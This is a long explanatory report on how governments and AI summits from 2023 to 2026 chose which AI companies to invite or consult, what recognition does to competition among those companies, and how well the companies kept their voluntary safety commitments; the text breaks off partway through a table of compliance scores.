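# How governments, summits and nonprofits choose which AI companies to engage with, and what this does to competition among them

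## What does an AI company gain when an outside institution engages with it?

Selective engagement is an outside institution's choice to invite, consult, partner with or publicly endorse some AI developers and not others. Governments, summit hosts, advisory bodies and civil-society groups have made many such choices since 2023, mostly among a few companies that compete hard. An invitation or a board seat can give a company standing, information and a say in the rules, and its rivals may not get these benefits.

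### The companies and the institutions

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In late 2026 the American ones include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google, Meta, and xAI, which the rocket company SpaceX owns. Microsoft and Amazon also build models. China has Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and France has Mistral. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, mostly because it had pursued business customers early. The article also listed Anthropic as one of three American companies that could go public within the year at more than $1 trillion each. No company had ever listed on a US exchange at that value.

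The outside institutions include governments, some of which run technical institutes that test models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Several governments have hosted international AI summits since 2023. The United Nations, the OECD, nonprofits, trade unions and churches also consult companies. Governments do so partly because they lack the knowledge themselves. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found technical expertise in advanced AI concentrated in "a handful of companies", and expected voluntary information-sharing to prove insufficient as those companies have more to lose from openness.

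Engagement takes four main forms. An invitation is a place at a single event. For example, *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Vice President Kamala Harris received the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House in May 2023. An advisory seat lasts longer and puts someone from the company on a body that drafts advice for a government or an international organisation. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to a government or summit, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The company might promise to publish a safety framework, its policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model poses them. In a partnership, the two sides work together over time, as when a government institute tests a company's model before release.

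### Recognition

Any form of engagement may give the company recognition, the public standing it gains when an outside institution treats it as a responsible or necessary partner. The idea comes from the sociology of organisations, where it is usually called legitimacy. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines this as "a generalized perception or assumption" that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of the society around it. Because the perception has to be generalized, a seat at one meeting adds to a company's legitimacy only if people take it as a judgement on the company as a whole.

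Suchman divided legitimacy into three kinds by its source. It is pragmatic when the audience has something to gain from the organisation, moral when the audience approves of it, and cognitive when people take the organisation for granted. A government that invites a developer because it needs access to the developer's models confers pragmatic legitimacy. A nonprofit that works with a company because it admires the company's testing confers moral legitimacy, the only kind that need have anything to do with safety. If the same few companies turn up at every summit, officials may in time stop asking why those companies were chosen, which is cognitive legitimacy. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, illustrates this with the old business saying that nobody ever lost their job by buying IBM, because a manager who chose any other supplier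 had to explain the choice.

Legitimacy can also affect competition. Deephouse and colleagues cite a 1970s argument that an organisation can remove some of its competition by convincing the public that its rivals are not legitimate. They also cite studies in which endorsed non-profits in Toronto survived longer, and others that link legitimacy to the price of newly listed shares. Findings like these need care, because the endorsed organisations may have been stronger to begin with. That would be a selection effect, meaning a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined. Much of the evidence on AI companies has the same weakness.

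### How recognition could affect competition

Customers and investors mostly cannot tell a careful developer from one that only sounds careful. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad discount all sellers' claims equally. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which about 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Such investors may well rely on someone else's judgement, and a government's invitation is easy to interpret. Buyers can also make a voluntary mark a condition of sale. No law required SOC 2, an independent audit of how a company handles customer data, but large corporate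 customers began to demand it from suppliers.

The most direct recent evidence on how customers respond comes from Anthropic, which lost the US government's favour. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and the Department of War labelled it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors in October that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases. That is weak evidence by itself, since such filings routinely list things that might go wrong. Customers' actions are stronger evidence, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of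 U.S. Credibility* reports that several defence contractors had already begun to move to other AI providers. But they may have done so to protect their own government work rather than because they trusted Anthropic less.

Gaining standing with one audience can make a company lose standing with another. In the opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic presents its legal form as consistent with a commitment to AI safety. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the prospectus also lists "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" among the possible results of the company's stance on safety.

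Recruitment should work in much the same way, though the evidence does not yet establish this. Few people can build frontier models, and some of them care whom they build for, so a developer that safety groups treat as responsible could find hiring easier. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock counts AI workers, along with competitors, consumers and regulators, among the audiences who draw conclusions from a company's conduct.

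A company that meets with officials may also learn early what a government intends. On the day of the May 2023 meeting, the White House publicly announced that it would introduce policies on how federal agencies buy and use AI, which could influence the wider market. Any advantage the four companies had would therefore have come from hearing which concerns officials raised in the meeting and how strongly they held them. Advance notice is most useful when companies need a long time to prepare to comply, such as when they must build a testing team.

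Engagement can help a company shape rules as well as hear about them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests in the answer. The result can be regulatory capture, in which special interests steer what the state does. The article lists fast innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and AI has all three. In June 2026, a US executive order asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) relays reports that, before lobbying, the period had been 90 days. Capture can also happen without new rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance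 of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that large technology firms have often turned existing regulation to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers against competitors.

Recognition might also weaken the demand for binding law. If companies appear to be dealing with a problem, voters and officials may see less need to legislate. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) tested this in experiments where voters, environmental activists and government officials read about firms' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. A later replication casts doubt on that result for the general public. It found no effect in the full sample, and an effect of under two points out of 100 among participants who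 had passed a check that they had taken in the information, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023).

A pledge that only a few AI companies sign can set them apart, but judging by the 2017 results, it would do little to hold off a law. If every company signed, the pledge might hold off a law, but it would no longer distinguish any of them. A delay in legislation also benefits developers that no government invited, so it helps the industry more than it helps any one company against its rivals.

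### What earns a place

The value of recognition to the public depends on why a company was selected. One reason is its capability or market position. An official explained Meta's absence from the May 2023 meeting by saying that the White House had wanted companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products, and gave no reason related to safety.

Nationality also affects how governments treat AI companies. The US government used supply-chain laws against Anthropic that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, were designed for threats from foreign adversaries, with the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE and the Russian firm Kaspersky in mind. Industrial policy also favors domestic companies. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a US government that removes obstacles for its own AI industry while limiting exports of advanced chips to China.

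A company can also qualify for engagement by joining a voluntary programme. Environmental regulators have long used such programmes, and Coglianese and Nash describe rewards ranging from public recognition to limited regulatory relief. Participants in the US National Environmental Performance Track had to report less often and got more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits (Innes and Sam 2008). That programme also screened applicants on their record, so selection can depend on both a company's willingness to join and its past conduct.

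The remaining basis for selection is demonstrated safety practice. The Canadian province of British Columbia, for example, decided to give access to its timber only to contractors who could show that they and their subcontractors met acceptable safety standards. Deephouse and colleagues quote the responsible minister's condition for winning a tender: "they are a safe company and they meet our standards".

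### When outsiders can learn something from a pledge

A government that wants to choose AI companies based on safety has to find out which ones are careful, and every company will claim to be. Economists approach this problem through costly signals, which are acts that are easier for a careful company than for a careless one and so let outsiders tell the two apart.

Suppose recognition is worth 10 units to any company that gets it, and half of all companies are careful. A government offers recognition in return for one of two acts.

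| Act | Cost to a careful company | Cost to a careless company | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a statement of principles | 1 | 1 | Both, each gaining 9 |
| Let outside inspectors test every model before release | 4 | 15 | Only the careful company, gaining 6; the careless one would lose 5 |

Every company signs the statement, so half the signatories are careful, the same share as among all companies, and the government still can't tell which ones they are. Inspection costs the careful company little because it already tests its models, while the careless company would have to hire a team and hold back products. Only careful companies accept inspection, so acceptance identifies them. This works only if recognition is worth more than inspection costs a careful company and less than it costs a careless one. If recognition became worth 20 and inspection cost the careless company 15, that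 company would gain 5 by accepting too, and the government could no longer tell the two apart unless inspectors could also fail a company.

The reasoning goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973), which analyzes how employers use education to judge workers' productivity. In its example, some workers produce 1 and others 2, and a given amount of schooling costs the less productive workers twice as much. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount of schooling, y*, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises a worker's pay by 1. That much schooling costs the less productive workers y*, which isn't worthwhile if y* is above 1, and the more productive workers y*/2, which is worthwhile if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, but a higher one in that range costs the more productive workers more and gives employers no new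 information. A safety test stricter than necessary to identify careful developers would burden them in a similar way, though it might still be worth having if it made the models safer.

*Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) shows that a signal can also distinguish careful companies from careless ones when it costs both the same but benefits careful ones more. If inspection cost every company 8, and a careless company gained only 5 from recognition because attentive customers would soon discover its carelessness, that company would still avoid inspection.

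Most voluntary commitments are easy to make, so their value as signals depends on what a company would lose by breaking them. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, defines costly signals as statements or actions that lead to political, reputational or monetary losses if the sender fails to follow through. It includes public commitments to test AI models. In the example above, suppose a company loses 1 by signing a pledge and another 30 if it is caught breaking it. A careless company that expects to be caught half the time won't sign, because its expected loss is 16. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the expected loss falls to 4 and the careless company signs. A pledge is therefore only as informative as the checking behind it. Rosenstock similarly argues that statements of ethical commitment cannot work as signals without a robust connection to what companies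 do. She also warns that a company may be unable to send a costly signal and still keep up with its competitors.

### Three claims and how to test them

People who favour engagement, and people who distrust it, make three claims about its effect.

One claim is that engagement rewards real safety practice. Evidence for it would be that chosen companies test more thoroughly and keep more of their promises than comparable companies outside, and the strongest evidence would be that companies lose their place when they break their promises. Evidence against it would be that places depend on size, or that companies that broke a pledge still attend the next summit without consequence. The claim could hold even if the chosen companies were already careful, because a reward can properly go to them, but that would weaken the stronger claim that engagement makes companies careful. To support the stronger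 claim, researchers would have to follow members before and after joining and compare them with similar non-members over the same years.

Critics more often claim that engagement entrenches the leading companies, giving them a lasting advantage that does not come from better products or better safety. Signs of entrenchment would include rules that follow the advice of the invited companies and burden smaller rivals most, or government contracts that only the invited companies can win. The claim would be weaker if newcomers were invited as soon as they caught up, or if rules constrained the largest developers most. Market leaders often stay ahead without help, so inviting the same companies three years in a row is weak evidence of entrenchment.

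The third claim is that engagement changes racing, in which companies cut safety work to go faster because a rival may get there first. Engagement could reduce racing or increase it. Rosenstock describes beneficial AI development as a collective action problem, in which even well-meaning companies cannot sustain better practices alone, and suggests that credible signals of cooperative intent could make it safer for each to hold back. But where governments choose which companies to invite by capability, recognition gives companies another reason to get ahead, and a company might cut safety work to win it. The best evidence would be release dates and testing times that changed when companies stood to gain or lose recognition. If companies kept the same schedule regardless of recognition, the claim would fail. Formal models and experiments can at least show which conditions should matter.

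These claims are compatible. For example, a government might offer a testing partnership to the most careful developer, which also happens to be the largest. The partnership would reward safety, but it would also give the company months of notice about coming rules, helping it keep its lead for reasons unrelated to its products. One rival might then build a testing team in the hope of getting the next partnership, while another might decide it can only catch up by releasing sooner.

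## Who was invited to the AI summits, and on what basis?

Between May 2023 and June 2026, heads of AI companies met political leaders at the White House, four international summits and a G7 lunch. Each time, the host government chose which companies to invite, or at least which to include in the main room. When officials explained their choices, they mostly cited the power of a company's models and its home country, and said very little about how carefully it tested those models.

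### The White House, May 2023

The White House wanted only current leaders in AI, so it invited Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and left out Meta. Meta was leading by some measures. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had just called AI the company's largest single investment, and its chief technology officer claimed it had one of the world's leading research institutes. But Meta did not expect to sell generative AI until around December, and Mollman mentions a leaked memo in which its executives discussed having been late to adopt the right hardware. Officials evidently judged leadership by the products people could already use, rather than by research or spending.

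The same administration had chosen car makers differently. In August 2021 it held a meeting on electric vehicles without Tesla, the clear leader in making them. The press secretary noted that the guests were the three largest employers of United Auto Workers members. Officials chose market leadership as the test for AI companies and could have chosen a different one.

Officials did not ask the four companies for anything that could be checked. They discussed the need to develop AI ethically and responsibly, and one official told reporters that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. Meta was excluded from this conversation, but it was one of the seven companies that agreed to voluntary safety commitments with the White House later in 2023.

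### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak appointed the technology investor Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave, as his representatives to prepare it. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials promised a "small and focused discussion" among about 100 people. Clifford said the limit was partly due to the size of the venue, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), and that many start-ups and investors had wanted to come. The only companies there would be those "building the most powerful models".

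The actual list was much looser than that. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 companies and related organisations, half of them headquartered in the United States. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees includes the chip designers ARM and Graphcore, the German defence company Helsing and the trade body techUK, none of which was building a rival to ChatGPT. It also includes the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent.

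Places at one meeting on the second day mattered more, because that was where Sunak wanted something from the companies. Britain drew up a separate guest list for it. Clifford explained the choice to MPs a week later, in evidence included in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He and his colleagues started with the "White House seven", the companies that had agreed to the American commitments, and added two. Mistral, then a new, well-funded French company, got a place because it released its models openly and could speak for that side of the industry. Elon Musk's xAI got the other. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists all nine: Amazon, Anthropic, Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind), Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

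Britain started from the American list, which is roughly how Suchman's cognitive legitimacy would begin. But it also invited two young companies that were not on that list, which is some evidence against the claim that the early choices locked newcomers out. Clifford hoped the group would grow to include any company "sufficiently close to the frontier" that nobody could know during training what its model would be able to do.

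Accounts differ on what the nine companies agreed to. Clifford told MPs that they would work with governments, including national security bodies, to test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. In the softer published statement, the leaders and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, accepted that testing should happen before and after release, and gave most of the specific tasks to governments. Clifford also conceded that a company could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Three leading laboratories had already promised Britain access to their models that summer, so the meeting mainly widened an existing arrangement.

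Alibaba and Tencent had no part in this. Clifford said that Britain had always planned a session for "like-mindeds" only, and that China had not refused anything. His reasons were that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China, and that the testing was intrusive enough to need governments with a history of security co-operation. The session therefore excluded Chinese developers because of their nationality, however capable their models were. Chinese officials instead attended a parallel meeting of ministers, which agreed to commission a scientific report on AI.

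### Who objected to the Bletchley list

Some start-ups and investors were unhappy before the summit opened. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, told Tech Monitor (2023) that governments might make decisions without hearing from the people doing the work. Victor Botev of the Oslo start-up Iris.ai argued in The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023) that smaller companies and open-source developers often come up with new ideas, but nobody listens to them on regulation. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which had a place at the summit, was more enthusiastic.

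The larger protest came from civil society. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and experts sent Sunak an open letter. The signatories included Amnesty International and large union confederations such as Britain's TUC and the American AFL-CIO. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter's main charge, that the summit was a "closed door event" about the remote dangers of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The signatories wanted to discuss harms people already suffered, such as losing a job because of an algorithm or getting an unfair loan decision because of a postcode.

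The attendee list partly supports this complaint. None of the 46 academic and civil society bodies on it was a trade union, so the TUC was right that working people had no seat. But those bodies outnumbered the 40 from industry, and two of them, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, had signed the letter. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside Clifford, told MPs that reporters had exaggerated the split between groups worried about present harms and those worried about future ones. Clifford added that British researchers had shown the summit a model giving less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class.

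Neither answer covers the second day, when only political leaders and nine developers attended the meeting on testing. The government had sent most outside groups to workshops before the summit, at places such as the Royal Society and the British Academy. People outside the meeting could comment on what companies should promise but could not negotiate it.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. According to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, they followed the Bletchley invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The leaders met online. South Korea's presidential office said four American companies (OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon) and South Korea's Samsung would join them, according to Michigan Public (2024).

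According to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies at Seoul were to report on how they were keeping the promises they had made at Bletchley. No other gathering came as close to making companies answer for their conduct. Still, the companies were reporting on themselves, and one of them, Samsung, had not been among the nine developers at the Bletchley testing session.

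The Seoul summit was smaller than Bletchley, and academia and civil society were cut more than industry. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) list of participants has 18 entries from industry, down from 40, and nine from academia and civil society, down from 46. More Korean companies attended, however, with LG AI Research and SK Telecom joining Naver and Samsung, which had also been at Bletchley.

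Sixteen companies signed a pledge on the first day, promising among other things to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Companies did not have to sign to attend. Tencent, LG AI Research and SK Telecom are on the participants' list but did not sign, while the Chinese developer Zhipu and the American company Inflection AI signed but are not on the list. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) describes the signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", which refers to their importance rather than their safety record.

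Zhipu's signature was a change, because Britain had kept Chinese developers out of the testing agreement six months earlier. This was probably because the two documents required different things. A company can publish its own safety policy without letting a foreign government inspect its models, and Clifford had thought such inspections impossible with China.

### Paris, February 2025

France broadened the series. French officials told CSIS in 2024 that safety would be one of five topics, and they changed the name from "Safety Summit" to "Action Summit". *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people took part, ten times as many as at Bletchley, and that the meeting took place amid deregulation and hostility to talk of safety in President Trump's first months back in office. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British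 defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the summit revealed "deep fractures" in international AI governance.

LG's invitation to the French summit is weak evidence that France did not require companies to have signed the Seoul pledge. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the chief executive of Naver and the chief technical officer of Samsung would attend, and that the president of LG AI Research had been invited. Naver and Samsung had signed the pledge, but LG had not. This is only one company, and LG may have been invited as part of Korea's national delegation. Still, France was the host most likely to require signing, because the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due before its summit.

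### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation. Alanoca and Okolo give the recorded attendance as 600,000. *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* (Krishnan, 2026) lists the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) among the guests.

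With that many people on the site, the organisers chose between them through the timetable. Most of what mattered to companies happened on Thursday 19 February, the fourth day. Prime Minister Narendra Modi formally opened the summit and chaired a round table of chief executives, and his technology minister announced a set of company pledges. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, said that civil society organisations could not get into that day's main discussions, which the technology executives attended. People could enter the summit freely and still have no chance to question those executives. Nelson was speaking on a panel that the organisers had put in a distant room, in the last session of the last day.

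The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, mapped the agenda and came to a similar view. Its founding director, Apar Gupta, told Krishnan that the summit's design "treats global tech companies as equals to national governments", and so makes it normal for them to help write the rules. Amnesty International called the event largely ineffective at advancing binding protections for rights.

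The summit's dates kept other people away, because they overlapped with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) quotes a participant who found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". China's government endorsed the summit's closing declaration, along with more than 80 other countries and international bodies, so the low Chinese turnout looks more like the result of bad scheduling than of a decision to exclude China. The effect on companies was much the same, though, since a developer whose staff are at home for the holiday cannot meet ministers or investors in New Delhi.

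The pledges were the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory* (2026), from a business consultancy, names eleven companies behind them. Seven were foreign: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four, BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket, were Indian, and their models were well behind the most capable ones. They made two promises:

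- to analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, so that governments can follow the effects on jobs, skills and productivity
- to improve the testing of models across different languages and cultures, particularly in the Global South.

Neither promise deals with the dangers that had brought governments to Bletchley. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, says that people talked in the corridors about child safety, national security and loss of control, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive, saying "that there were any commitments at all is a good sign", and hoped that binding agreements would follow.

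Outsiders also can't learn much from the promises about which companies are careful. Anthropic said at the summit that India had become its second-largest market, and a company in that position has a commercial reason to make its models work in Hindi or Tamil whether or not it signs anything. Publishing usage figures may be a burden, but no more so for a careless developer than for a careful one. India largely wanted investment from its guests. Ministers spoke of more than $200 billion over two years, OpenAI agreed to rent capacity in an Indian data centre, and some policymakers told Nolan that the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

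### Évian, June 2026

The G7 summit that France hosted at Évian-les-Bains in June 2026 went back to a short guest list. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026) took the names from a list the French presidential office released. According to Quartz (2026), President Emmanuel Macron personally invited Altman, and it was Altman's first G7.

Reuters' *Tech executives to attend G7 summit as leaders address AI, online safety* lists eleven attendees named by French officials, who said the list was incomplete. Five were from American companies: Altman, Amodei, Hassabis (whose laboratory is in London but belongs to Google), Alexandr Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. The others ran or represented Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Synthesia from Britain, Sakana AI from Japan and Sarvam AI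 from India, a guest country at the summit. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) adds Domyn from Italy, which means that every G7 country had at least one company represented.

The American laboratories on that list were invited because they led the field, and most of the others because each government wanted a company of its own there. Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, do not compete with OpenAI to build the most capable general model. Europeans and Canadians had a new reason to want their own companies there, because a week earlier the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic had suspended them for everyone. Amodei was invited despite Anthropic's quarrels with Washington, and the organisers seated him next to Macron.

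At the lunch, whose theme was "safe, rapid and effective deployment", the companies made requests of governments. Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). Axios' *New global order* reports some of the closed-door remarks. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over the introduction of advanced AI. Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Altman asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks, and told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." The meeting produced no binding commitments.

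All three were asking for more oversight, so they weren't simply lobbying to be left alone. But it would matter a great deal who ran the new body. American developers already know the officials who would lead a US standards body. Mistral sells itself partly on independence from American suppliers, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had argued in New Delhi that every organisation needs control of its own "turn-on and turn-off button". Aidan Gomez of Cohere came to Évian hoping to extend his company's partnerships on national AI systems to all the G7 countries. France had invited the smaller companies, so they could at least make the opposing case.

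The invitation also had value beyond the summit itself. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing on 1 June and OpenAI on 8 June, and The Next Web's *Altman, Amodei, and Hassabis are heading to the G7* (2026) described "obvious reputational value" for both in appearing at a summit on responsible AI. Altman, Amodei and Wang each posed for photographs with Macron, in a chair normally used by a visiting president or prime minister. Nobody has shown that investors paid any attention.

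### Who kept coming back

| Gathering | AI companies present or taking part | Evident basis of selection | What the host wanted from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, May 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Leading consumer products | A discussion of responsible development |
| Bletchley Park, testing session, November 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | Closeness to the frontier, and a home in a friendly country | Co-operation with government testing |
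| Seoul, May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, LG AI Research, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, SK Telecom, Technology Innovation Institute, Tencent, xAI | The Bletchley list, with more companies from the host country | Reports on earlier promises, and a new pledge |
| Paris, February 2025 (Korean guests only) | Naver, Samsung; LG AI Research had an invitation | Unclear, but signing the Seoul pledge was apparently not required | Safety frameworks, from those who had signed in Seoul |
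| New Delhi, February 2026 (companies behind the pledges) | Amazon, Anthropic, BharatGen, Cohere, Gnani AI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sarvam AI, Soket | Market position, or being Indian | Usage data, tests in more languages, and investment |
| Évian, June 2026 (incomplete list) | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Salesforce, Sarvam AI, Synthesia | Capability for the American laboratories, nationality for most others | Nothing binding |

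Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every row except the one for Paris, which covers only Korean guests. Market leaders often stay ahead without help, so changes among the other companies are more informative. Meta was included within months of being excluded. Cohere and Mistral kept returning although neither led the field, while Inflection AI stopped appearing after signing in Seoul. Companies with capital or a government behind them could join the guest list fairly easily, but it was much harder for Chinese developers, regardless of what they built.

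### The case for inviting companies whatever their conduct

Clifford made the hosts' case most fully. Before Bletchley, he denied that Britain was helping large companies to "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. He argued that a company whose systems might be dangerous should face more scrutiny, while one with a narrower focus should be free to innovate. On this view, an invitation is more a means of scrutiny than an honour, and a host who invited only careful companies would leave out the ones that most needed questioning.

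Clifford also thought competition was making voluntary restraint harder. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, which he called the responsible thing to do, but it had no serious rival in chatbots at the time. He told MPs that with the next model, each month of testing would be a month in which customers did not have the product, and the pressure to release early would be very large. If he is right, a promise from one careful company achieves little, because its rivals can use the delay to overtake it, so the host needs all the competing companies to attend.

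There is also a practical argument against excluding companies. Private companies don't know enough about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them properly, and governments can't test a model without access to it. Where no law compels a developer to give access, officials have to ask for it, and shutting the company out first would make that harder. In 2023, officials could hardly have ranked developers by safety. Mian told MPs that relying on the companies' own tests meant letting them mark their own homework, which was partly why Britain was setting up its AI Safety Institute.

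This is a better argument for bringing the most capable developers together with people who can examine their models than for giving them public honours, such as a photograph with the president. It works only if scrutiny follows the invitation, and scrutiny declined over the series. Britain asked for access to models before release, and Seoul's hosts asked for progress reports and published policies. India asked for usage data and language tests, and the leaders at Évian mostly listened. The leading companies kept their places throughout, and by 2026 they were getting at least as much recognition as in 2023 while giving up less in return. A host could invite every frontier developer to talks on testing and reserve public honours for those with a record of keeping their word, but none of these hosts seems to have tried this.

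### Geneva and the Manchester Compact

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Little is public yet about which companies it will invite or whether it will admit people as openly as India did. Alanoca and Okolo want civil society groups to help design the agenda, dates that let people from every region attend, and help with visas and costs in one of the world's most expensive cities. They have some reason to worry, since almost half of the speakers at a yearly AI conference in Geneva came from technology companies in 2025. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, runs that conference.

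The Geneva summit will also be the deadline for the usage data that companies promised in New Delhi. The Swiss can easily check whether each company has published its findings. If companies that have published nothing are treated the same as the rest, it will be hard to argue that a place at the summit depends on keeping promises.

On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced a separate plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of the technology. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments would sign it, but disclosure and independent checks need companies' co-operation, so Britain will again have to decide which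 developers to consult. This time the Chinese government will take part in the talks, which will make it harder for Britain to exclude Chinese developers from those on testing, as it did at Bletchley.

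## Do companies keep the commitments they are praised for?

AI companies have mostly kept promises to publish documents but have been much less reliable about promises that could delay a product. The evidence comes from the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024, and companies' own pledges to stop work on a model that became too dangerous. All were voluntary, and outsiders know about compliance mainly from what the companies chose to publish.

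### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Under the eight commitments, they promised to attack their own models as a malicious user might (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and each other, and guard their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. They also promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

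The July version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. That excluded existing models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could sign without changing a product it already sold. In September the White House extended the commitments to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, but it set up no way to check whether anyone complied.

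In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording from the commitments, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and no point if the documents fell short or the search found no evidence. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The team ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company could influence its score by deciding what to publish.

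| Company | Score | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | July 2023 | Yes |
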